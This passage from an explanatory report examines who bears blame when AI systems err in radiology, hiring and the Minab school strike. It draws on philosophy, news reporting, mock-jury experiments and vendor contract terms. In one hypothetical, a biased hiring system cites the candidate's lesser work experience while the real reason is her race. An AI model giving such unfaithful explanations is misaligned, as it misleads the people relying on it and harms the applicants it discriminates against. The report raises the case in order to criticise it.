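Developers have less direct control over how a system behaves than programmers used to. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) explains that people wrote the rules in older AI systems. In machine learning, people set the goal, and the rules develop inside the model during training. Programmers can still measure how often the model is right on cases where they know the answer.

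This measurement gives developers knowledge that the gap argument leaves out. The developer of Rapid OH knows that, in testing, its software missed about one in ten scans with obstructive hydrocephalus. It cannot predict which patients the software will miss, but it can be confident that the software will miss some. A company that sold a system with an unacceptable error rate, or hid the rate from hospitals, could not excuse itself by saying that it had no way to know which patient would die.

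But a developer who foresees errors is not blameworthy if releasing the system was justified. Baum and colleagues imagine the least biased hiring system anyone could build, which still treats a few applicants unfairly. Its developers may have done nothing wrong, particularly if human managers would have treated more people unfairly. Developers may also be unable to find a bias in advance, because their data often leave out characteristics such as sexual orientation.

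Verdicchio and Perin argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they lack self-awareness, so responsibility stays with the people who create and use them. Those people have the task of managing the risks, but some harms may be nobody's fault. Verdicchio and Perin analyse human responsibility in terms of meaningful control and due diligence, and everyone involved might have been diligent.

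### Blame shared among many people

Even if neither the user nor the developer is at fault, others may be, such as the managers who chose the system or the staff who set its alert threshold. Baum and colleagues discuss the difficulty of assigning blame in such cases, known as the problem of many hands. It may be impossible to find out who was at fault, or each person's contribution may have been harmless on its own. Companies can also exploit the confusion to avoid blame they deserve.

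Suppose a developer mentions deep in a manual that its system is unreliable with one type of scanner. The hospital owns that type, but nobody there reads the warning. The radiologist works a little too fast because the system has always been right, and a patient dies. The developer, the hospital and the radiologist each deserve some blame, though perhaps only mild blame. The family may find it unsatisfying that the blame is not in proportion to the harm, but that does not mean nobody is to blame.

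Bleher and Braun think such cases call for better management. They describe responsibility in AI-supported medicine as diffused among many people, and think a gap arises when organisations manage this badly. Social psychologists also speak of diffused responsibility when nobody helps in an emergency because each bystander leaves it to the others. In the scanner example, the hospital could have made one named person responsible for checking compatibility. She would be to blame if she neglected the task, but if she did it well and an error still got through, there might be nobody to blame.

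### Sceptics about the gap

Lang and colleagues divide philosophers who deny that AI creates responsibility gaps into two groups. The first group holds that nobody has done wrong when a system that meets the accepted standard makes one of its expected errors. A factory may be allowed a certain share of defective goods, and a doctor who follows the standard of care does not wrong a patient when the treatment fails. Alex London adds that medicine was opaque before AI, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work and often can't fully explain their overall impression of a patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) makes the related point that good decisions can have bad outcomes.

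This reply is convincing for many diagnostic errors. If the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all acted well, the patient was unlucky and nobody is to blame. Lang and colleagues object that victims would then seem to have no moral right to compensation, but a society can compensate people for bad luck without blaming anyone. The reply is less convincing for April, because a low overall rate of discrimination does not make it acceptable to discriminate against her.

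The second group traces responsibility back to a person, such as the user or the programmer. Lang and colleagues place Daniel Tigard in this group and list Peter Königs among those who question whether the gaps exist. Bleher and Braun report Tigard's comparison with pet owners, whom people commonly hold responsible for damage their animals do, even when the owners had no direct control and could not have foreseen it.

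The comparison shows that someone can be obliged to answer for a harm and pay compensation even if they neither controlled nor foresaw it, but it does not show that they deserve blame. If a dog with no history of aggression slips out of a sound lead and bites a child, the owner should apologise and pay the medical bill, but few people would call her a bad owner. Tigard's example is therefore a good reply to the fear that nobody will be responsible in any sense, but it does not close the culpability gap.

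### Whether users need the system's reasons

Baum and colleagues do not think blame can reliably be traced to developers or buyers, so they want a person to make most high-stakes decisions and be directly responsible for them. They argue that this person also needs an explanation of the system's advice.

Suppose that Herbert, a human resources manager, makes the final hiring decision. An accredited system advises against hiring April because of its bias, and he follows the advice. He knows that he is rejecting her but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. According to Baum and colleagues, he is therefore not responsible for the discrimination. If the system had given an explanation that mentioned her race, he would have known. Even an explanation that mentioned only her college, hobbies and postcode might have made him suspicious enough to compare her with similar applicants.

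In another version, Herbert has already read the applications and put April in his top three, but the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have excluded her because people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which without an explanation, and Baum and colleagues consider it arbitrary whether he keeps April or follows the system. They conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when he already agrees with it and undermines his responsibility when he does not.

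A track record can make the choice less arbitrary. *Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler, 2024) considers a physician who is right in 85% of cases and a system that is right in 95%. If their errors are independent and each case has a yes-or-no answer, they would disagree in 370 of 2,000 cases, and the system would be right in 285 of those, or 77%. Without further evidence, the physician therefore has a good reason to defer to the system. In the other 85 disagreements, she would defer for the same reason and be wrong, and a culpability gap could arise in those cases.

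Baum and colleagues concede that track records sometimes help. But they point out that a track record can be hard to establish for a task such as finding the best applicant, and that the person and the system may have equally good records.

#### Good reasons that are not the real ones

On Baum and colleagues' account, an explanation has to give information that actually contributed to the recommendation, not "confabulations". The earlier tests of explanation methods suggest that users often can't tell which they have been given. Suppose the system marks April down because of her race but explains this by saying that she has less relevant work experience than the other candidates. She does have less, and experience matters for the job. Herbert checks her CV, agrees and rejects her.

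Herbert seems to have done everything Baum and colleagues ask. He has weighed the system's reasons against his own, and he can give April a respectable explanation. But he does not know that the system would have overlooked the same lack of experience in a white applicant. By their standard he is still not responsible for the discrimination, although April and his employer would have good reason to think he was. He could discover the bias only by comparing how the system treats similar applicants of different races, which an employer or auditor is better placed to do.

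Unfaithful reasons matter less when the user can test them against the evidence. In the earlier example, the system based its finding on the referral note but cited a crescent-shaped strip on the scan. The radiologist can look for the strip herself. If its shape and position justify reporting a bleed, she can take responsibility for the report regardless of what influenced the system. Herbert's check fails because the wrong is in how the system treats April compared with others, which her CV can't show.

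So users can sometimes be responsible without having a system's actual reasons, but plausible reasons are not always enough. Baum and colleagues suggest producing reasons with a simpler model that imitates the system in similar cases, much as LIME does. They say this model must be sufficiently faithful to the system, but Herbert would have to trust that it was.

### The physician's "ultimate" responsibility

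Official statements on medical AI often call for "ultimate" human responsibility without defining it. Herrmann and colleagues take the phrase to mean that the end user, here the physician, is responsible for countering any errors, and they doubt that physicians have the means to do so.

A physician knows a lot about when her own judgement is reliable. She can tell whether she is tired and whether the case resembles a textbook example. She knows much less about when to trust the system. Herrmann and colleagues mention an image model that identified a dragonfly as a manhole cover with a stated probability of 99%. Similarly, a scan that looks easy to her may be hard for the system, for instance because it came from a different imaging device, and she may be unable to tell.

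A heat map may not help her either. If it highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour, the system may have made a strange error or found a real correlation that doctors don't yet know about. Finding out which would take a research project. Surgeons have even less opportunity to investigate during open-heart surgery. Herrmann and colleagues describe a system under development that recommends stitching patterns for valve repair, where the surgeon can't stop for a long discussion.

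Some writers consider limiting the physician's ultimate responsibility, and want research into how far it should extend for different uses of AI. Their argument still leaves her with some duties. She can look at the images and overrule the system when she has important information that it lacks, such as what she felt when examining the patient. It would be fair to blame her for neglecting these things. But failing to catch every error is not a fault, because nobody could catch them all.

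Clinicians seem to expect responsibility to fall on physicians. Lang, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues (2025), in *Should Physicians Take the Rap?*, interviewed 14 cardiologists and six nurse coordinators about opaque decision-support systems in advanced heart failure. Some acknowledged a responsibility gap, while others denied that there was one or that it mattered for medical decisions. All 20 said that if anyone was responsible for the use and outcomes of such a system, it would be physicians.

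It was sometimes unclear whether the clinicians thought physicians should be responsible or merely expected them to be held responsible. The researchers themselves think this view of physician responsibility is probably inadequate as a moral position. The sample is also small and comes from one area of medicine, and physicians elsewhere have expressed different views. In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025), one physician says that he or she must always verify an AI system's conclusions, while another wants the company behind the system to share responsibility.

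### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby accept that opaque medical AI creates responsibility gaps. Drawing partly on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, they argue that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and companies should fill these gaps by voluntarily taking some responsibility for harms they do not strictly deserve blame for. After the missed tumour, for example, the radiologist might explain his decision to the family and apologise, the hospital might pay compensation, and the developer might investigate the error and publish its findings.

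They call this "forced supererogation", a term from Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, and it is "forced" when the only alternative is to do something wrong, even if blamelessly. If everyone involved with the missed tumour insisted on their innocence, each might be correct, but nobody would take responsibility for what happened to the family.

People can create new obligations for themselves this way, as they do when they make a promise. Once the radiologist has offered the family an explanation, he owes them one. But volunteering for blame does not make his earlier conduct careless. The proposal can therefore ensure that somebody answers, apologises and pays, but it does not provide what Baum and colleagues want for April, a person who deserves her anger.

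It also depends on who volunteers. A conscientious doctor may come forward while the developer's lawyers advise silence. Lang and colleagues try to avoid this by asking all the parties to take a share, but they cannot make anyone do so. If a hospital required its radiologists to accept responsibility for AI errors as a condition of employment, their acceptance would hardly be voluntary.

### The strike on a school in Minab

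On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two US cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial.

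When the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack in July, the US government had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings of its investigation. By 23 October the Pentagon had still not announced a release date. Most of what is publicly known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed sources.

The US military did use AI in the campaign. Senior officials said that it relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining data and supporting decisions, to identify priority targets, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. Accounts of what went wrong in Minab differ:

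- **Over-reliance on the software.** Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which summarises the report, adds that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.
- **Human error.** Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) attributes the strike to people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.
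- **A lost warning.** An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026).
- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.

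These accounts are partly compatible. The same people could have missed the analyst's note, ignored the general alerts and trusted the software too much.

The role of Claude, the Anthropic model the military used with Maven, is also disputed. The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

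David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg also described the Maven software as informing a human decision process, and did not report that it had ordered the attack. If Petraeus is right, at least one person can be asked to explain the decision to launch the missiles. Whether that person deserves blame depends on what they knew, how much time they had and what they could have checked.

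| If this account is correct | The person who approved the strike | Others who may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Staff trusted Maven too much | May be to blame, if they had the time and means to check | Commanders who set the pace and the procedures |
| Nobody saw the analyst's note | May have an excuse, unless they should have asked for a new review | Those responsible for passing on such warnings |
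| Officials ignored alerts about old intelligence | Is probably to blame, if the alerts reached them | Senior officials who put speed first |

On any of these accounts, Minab is a poor example of an error that nobody could check. Semafor reports that public information showed a school on the base, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Reviewers could have found the mistake by comparing recent images of the site with older ones, without knowing how Maven worked.

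## How observers and juries assign blame

Newspaper readers, jurors and others who judge an error may not know what the user could have checked, so they can blame or excuse the wrong person. Researchers study how these observers assign blame mostly by changing one detail in an invented case and seeing whether people's judgments change.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame, so the technology still looks sound. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

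Her aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without airspeed readings, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the alarm returned. The controls also gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing.

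French investigators listed several causes, including the frozen sensors, the aircraft's feedback to the crew, and the crew's training and reactions, but American news outlets led with the pilots. A typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had met that standard, so under these rules only the pilots could have failed.

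Elish does not claim that the pilots were faultless, since they had enough information to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they lacked practice, as Bainbridge had described. Elish finds a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that automatic braking had been off.

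Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the public learned of it only after months of inquiries. Elish infers that moral crumple zones, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, tend to form right after a well-publicised accident.

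Elish's idea implies that observers blame the person nearest to a failure more than that person's control warrants, and blame developers and managers less. Her cases illustrate this but can't show how common it is. To test it properly, researchers would need to vary how much control the user had and let observers choose whether to blame the user or the people behind the system.

### Mock juries and the missed brain bleed

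Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the best-known experiment on AI and malpractice in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes it as evidence that overruling an AI system can make a doctor more likely to lose a lawsuit.

The researchers recruited 1,334 US adults. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a missed lung cancer and a patient who died. All of them answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Answering "no" meant siding with the plaintiff (the patient or family who had sued).

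Each participant read one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff in each:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
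| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of people siding with the plaintiff was 16.6 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer than when the radiologist used no AI. When the AI missed the abnormality too, the share was not significantly lower than with no AI.

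Jurors may have had good reason to be harsher when the AI had flagged the scan. The flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again, and it is also some evidence that the bleed was visible. Hindsight probably explains why more than half of the participants sided with the plaintiff even without AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. Hindsight alone doesn't explain the flag's effect, because participants in every version knew there had been a bleed.

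Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced blame in the bleed case by 24.1 points when the AI had flagged the bleed and by 16 points when it had missed it. In the cancer case, blame fell by only 5.6 and 7.1 points. With roughly 136 people per version, differences that small could be due to chance.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the version of the study with the 50% error rate better than the one with the 1% rate, which makes the AI look very reliable. In the 1% version, participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed that such a reliable AI missed must have been hard to see.

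Lawyers could easily mislead jurors with either figure. If 1% of scans show a bleed, a useless system that never flags anything is also wrong in only 1% of its negative results. If half of a system's flags are wrong, a flagged scan still has a 50% chance of showing a bleed, which gives a radiologist a strong reason to look carefully at every flagged scan.

The experiment shows that an AI output changes how people judge the radiologist, but it only partly tests Elish's claim because participants couldn't find the hospital or the developer liable instead. A 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* by Johns Hopkins researchers comes closer to her claim. According to Bettelheim, the researchers noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argued that because people think the operator controls the technology, "responsibility unduly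 shifts to the human operator". The ranking supports the first half of Elish's claim, but showing that the shift is undue would also require knowing how much control the physicians had.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group published a second experiment in March 2026, in *Nature Health*, again about a radiologist who dismisses a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the scan was meant to rule out a bleed, and the patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

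In a study described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read one of two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she interpreted it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% found she had failed in her duty of care when she looked once, compared with 53% when she looked twice.

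The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions, so participants gave her credit for her procedure. This counts against a simple version of the crumple zone idea, in which observers blame the nearest person regardless of what that person did. The second version added both an extra reading and an opinion formed without the AI, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

A full second reading takes time, so the easiest way to get the legal benefit would be to look at the scan again for a few seconds. In a lawsuit, the report might still list two readings by the radiologist.

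### Following and rejecting treatment advice

Doctors also use AI to choose treatments, and its advice may differ from standard care, the treatment doctors normally give. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested legal scholars' prediction that jurors would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice.

In one experiment, participants read about an AI system that recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg every three weeks. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient comes to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

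Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants and extended it to Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, and not on lay jurors. The average ratings were:

| Participants | Accepted standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose | Rejected standard dose |
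|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | about 6.1 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to doctors who rejected standard advice and gave the unusual dose. Doctors who accepted unusual advice did better than the legal scholars had predicted. The 2020 participants rated them higher than doctors who rejected such advice and gave the standard dose, and in the later samples the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Following the AI therefore gives a doctor some protection, even when the advice turns out to be harmful.

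Tacconelli and colleagues say that their results replicate the earlier ones, and the order of the four US ratings is the same. But the gap between the highest and lowest rating shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, so the 2020 figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The smaller gap doesn't prove that Americans have become less impressed by AI advice, because the samples differ in more than their date.

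Most ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, meaning that participants generally thought a reasonable physician could have made the decision, even though it had harmed the patient. In the mock trials about missed findings, by contrast, about half or more of participants usually found against the radiologist. This may be because people regard choosing a dose as a matter of judgement but think a bleed is plainly visible on a scan.

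### The follow-or-override bind

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. Results from the brain-bleed experiment show that these two risks are unequal.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
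| **The doctor agrees** | The decision is correct | She may face blame for relying on a machine. When both had missed the bleed, 50.0% sided with the plaintiff. |
| **The doctor overrules it** | She may face blame for ignoring a warning. When she had dismissed a correct flag, 72.9% sided with the plaintiff. | The decision is correct |

A doctor who correctly overrules an AI system prevents a harm, so no one sues and no jury can give her credit. Juries see decisions to overrule only when they go badly. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to agree with the system more often than the evidence warrants.

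A radiologist can protect herself from blame by ordering another test. Suppose an AI flags a faint bright strip on a scan, and she puts the chance of a bleed at 1%. If an uncaught bleed causes a loss of 10,000, a follow-up scan that settles the question is worth 100 on average. If the scan costs 300, she shouldn't order it. But she doesn't pay the 300, and she would be the one in court if she dismissed the flag and missed a bleed. Doctors call tests ordered for this reason defensive medicine.

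Bettelheim and Penn State quote members of the research group who expect AI to encourage extra testing, which raises costs and causes patients anxiety. This remains a prediction, because the mock-jury experiments measured how jurors react, not what doctors order. Some of the extra tests would also be worthwhile, since a follow-up scan independently checks both the radiologist and the system. A test is defensive when the risk of a lawsuit, rather than the risk to the patient, tips the decision to order it.

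*Augmentation or erosion?* relays a recommendation that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice with reasons other than that the system gave it, and should record those reasons. This would take a radiologist perhaps a minute per disputed flag. These experiments did not test whether jurors would be more lenient towards a radiologist who had done it.

### Blame between teammates

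The mock juries judged only the radiologist. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to divide responsibility between two teammates who processed bank loans together. The team had made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and participants could not tell from the story which teammate had caused it. Some participants read about a person working with an AI system and others about two people. They assigned responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers placing more on the person the researchers were tracking.

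That person always received more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system than when the teammate was human. In the first study, 302 participants imagined themselves in the team and gave themselves 47.8 points of responsibility with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. In three further studies with about 1,500 participants in total, the difference was between 9 and 14 points. The difference appeared whether people judged themselves or someone else, and for both a minor filing error and falsified financial information.

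Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits that others have set, so they assume that the human teammate was free to question or overrule it. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who had already blamed the employee might then rate the employee as more autonomous. The researchers also did not preregister their hypotheses or analysis plans.

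In the first study, participants gave slightly more than half of the blame to the AI, although the name of the effect may suggest that people put most of it on the human. The slider only let participants divide blame between the human and the AI, so they could not assign any to the managers who set up the team or the company that built the software, whom Elish thinks observers overlook.

Still, the results suggest how a crumple zone could form. If observers assume by default that the human was free to overrule the machine, they will misjudge people who were not. The German bank's loan consultants, for example, could not change the tool's decisions, but a customer who assumed otherwise would have blamed them.

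In other experiments, people assigned machines substantial blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people blamed AI systems described as autonomous about as much as they blamed humans, a study with a similar result for bail decisions, and comparable findings for self-driving cars. Perceived autonomy could explain why these results differ from those of the loan studies. People may blame a car that seems to drive itself, but blame the driver when someone is behind the wheel to supervise it, as in the Uber crash.

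### Whether explanations move the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations could make it harder to hold someone responsible for an AI system's decisions, although many people hope explanations will make it easier. In their view, the explanations could draw attention away from the developer and towards the system or the affected person.

The argument that explanations may draw blame to an AI system starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, in which blaming someone is a response to the reasons they acted on. A system that gives reasons for a decision appears to act on reasons, so people may blame it. An explanation may also make the system seem more capable and deliberate, which tends to attract blame.

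Lima and colleagues argue that an explanation can make affected people seem to have had more control over a decision than they did. Suppose the bank's tool tells a refused applicant that it would have approved a loan of 8,000 instead of 10,000. An observer might conclude that she should have asked for less, but she learned about the limit only after the refusal and had no say in how the tool set it. Lima and colleagues also worry that developers could exploit this impression of control.

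They support some steps of the argument with experiments and others only with reasoning:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| People blame AI systems for harm | Experiments, regardless of whether the systems explained themselves |
| An explanation increases the blame on the system | Theory, plus research that links blame to perceived capability and intention |
| Explanations can give a false sense of understanding or control | Research on nonsensical explanations and on misled users, including some with AI training |
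| An explanation leads observers to blame the affected person | Reasoning only |

The link between perceived transparency and blame in the used-car experiment weakly supports the second claim. A direct test would show people the same wrongful refusal with and without an explanation, and ask them to divide the blame among the system, its developer, the bank, the employee and the applicant.

If Lima and colleagues are right, an explanation could partly protect the radiologist by leading people to blame the system. Elish's account suggests people would blame her anyway. In both cases, the developer gets less blame than it may deserve.

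### How responsible users feel

How responsible users feel may affect how carefully they check AI advice. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports growing evidence that AI weakens this sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about what one's actions may do to others. The article distinguishes it from liability for damage and from deserving punishment.

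In one study, people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take back control. Respondents generally accepted responsibility when operating such a car. But their sense of agency, or feeling of control over what happens, did not significantly influence whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

This can be reconciled with the loan studies, in which people took on more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI system. Those participants were dividing up responsibility for a mistake that had already happened, whereas the driving study was about staying ready to prevent one, and a person can accept that an error would be her fault and still do little to avoid it.

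Many doctors expect to take the blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a bad outcome involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that "it's still going to be the doctor", because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system. Other interviewees were unsure whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable, and worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with AI advice.

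### From mock juries to real verdicts

Participants in these experiments read a short story and give an answer, while real jurors hear witnesses for days, including medical experts for each side, and must reach a verdict together. An expert could explain that the strip on the scan was ambiguous, or that most radiologists would have ordered another scan. Tobia and colleagues note that jurors might systematically favour experts who support following AI advice, which would change the study's results.

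The percentages are also shares of individuals, not of jury verdicts. Suppose a court drew juries of twelve at random from people like the participants in the brain-bleed experiment. A majority of jurors would favour the plaintiff at the first vote in about 56% of juries if the radiologist had used no AI, and in about 92% if she had dismissed a correct AI flag. The difference between the two cases would be 36 points for juries, compared with 17 points for individuals. Discussion and expert testimony could widen that difference or remove it.

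Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The experiments still matter for these cases, because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. But a settlement also depends on things the experiments' stories leave out or fix in advance, such as how much money is at stake and whether the doctor's decision caused the harm.

The experiments also cover only cases in which the patient was harmed, so they can't show which choice gives a doctor the lower overall risk of losing a lawsuit. Suppose jurors find against 73% of doctors who wrongly dismiss a flag and 50% of those who wrongly agree with the system. If one in 1,000 of a doctor's dismissals and one in 500 of her agreements are wrong, and every harmed patient sues, she would lose 0.73 lawsuits per 1,000 dismissals and 1 per 1,000 agreements. Dismissing flags would then be safer for her, even though jurors judge wrong dismissals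 more harshly.

Real cases that could test these predictions are only beginning to appear. Bettelheim reports few legal precedents on how AI affects malpractice in fields like radiology. A September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* says that NHS Resolution has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England.

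## How contracts, disclaimers and insurance move the risk

A hospital and its software suppliers have usually agreed in writing how to divide the cost of an error long before a jury hears about it. Suppose a hospital buys software that detects abnormalities on brain scans. The vendor pays a model developer for a language model that turns the detections into a draft report for the radiologist. The software detects a small bleed, but the language model leaves it out of the draft. The radiologist signs the report, the patient suffers brain damage, and a court orders the hospital to pay her $2 million.

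The vendor has a contract with the model developer, the hospital with the vendor, and the radiologist with the hospital. The patient has no contract with either company. Real chains are often longer. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, also include the suppliers of data and computing power, and note that firms often disclose little about whose products they depend on. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns in Medical Brief's *Potential of medical liability pitfalls with increasing AI use* that after a harm, the parties may blame one another, and their contracts may already have reallocated the liability.

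### What each clause does

Most AI contracts tell the customer to check the output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to "always verify the information" and not to rely "primarily or solely on the output". Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to June 2025, business customers must also warn their own users that factual claims "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". Clinical vendors add their own disclaimers. RamSoft's *AI Disclaimer*, for radiology software, places "ultimate responsibility" for diagnosis with licensed healthcare providers.

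A duty to verify lets the companies argue in a dispute that the customer failed to catch the software's error, though the duty does not by itself require anyone to pay.

A warranty is a promise about quality, and a buyer can claim compensation if the seller breaks it. Anthropic supplies its outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, but not that their content will be accurate. A model can therefore omit a bleed from a medical report without its developer breaking any promise.

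Some terms of service forbid certain uses altogether. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March, bars developers from using the service "in clinical practice" or in any way that needs approval from a medical device regulator. OpenAI forbids customers from using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images. Such a ban can protect patients if the company enforces it. It also gives the company a defence, because a vendor that ignored the ban broke the contract first. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January, also bars individuals from using output about a person to make medical, credit or employment decisions about that person. A doctor who treats a patient on the advice of her private ChatGPT account has broken these terms even if the advice is right.

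Contracts also assign responsibility for the data that goes into the system. In its March 2026 licence, the radiology company Lunit (2026) makes the customer "solely responsible and liable" for the accuracy and quality of its data. This is reasonable if a hospital mislabels a scan. But when a system misses a bleed, the hospital may be unable to show whether a poor image or a poor model caused the error.

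A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Anthropic and OpenAI both cap most claims by business customers at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives the same cap for the December 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement. For individuals, OpenAI's cap is 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) sets the cap at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic.

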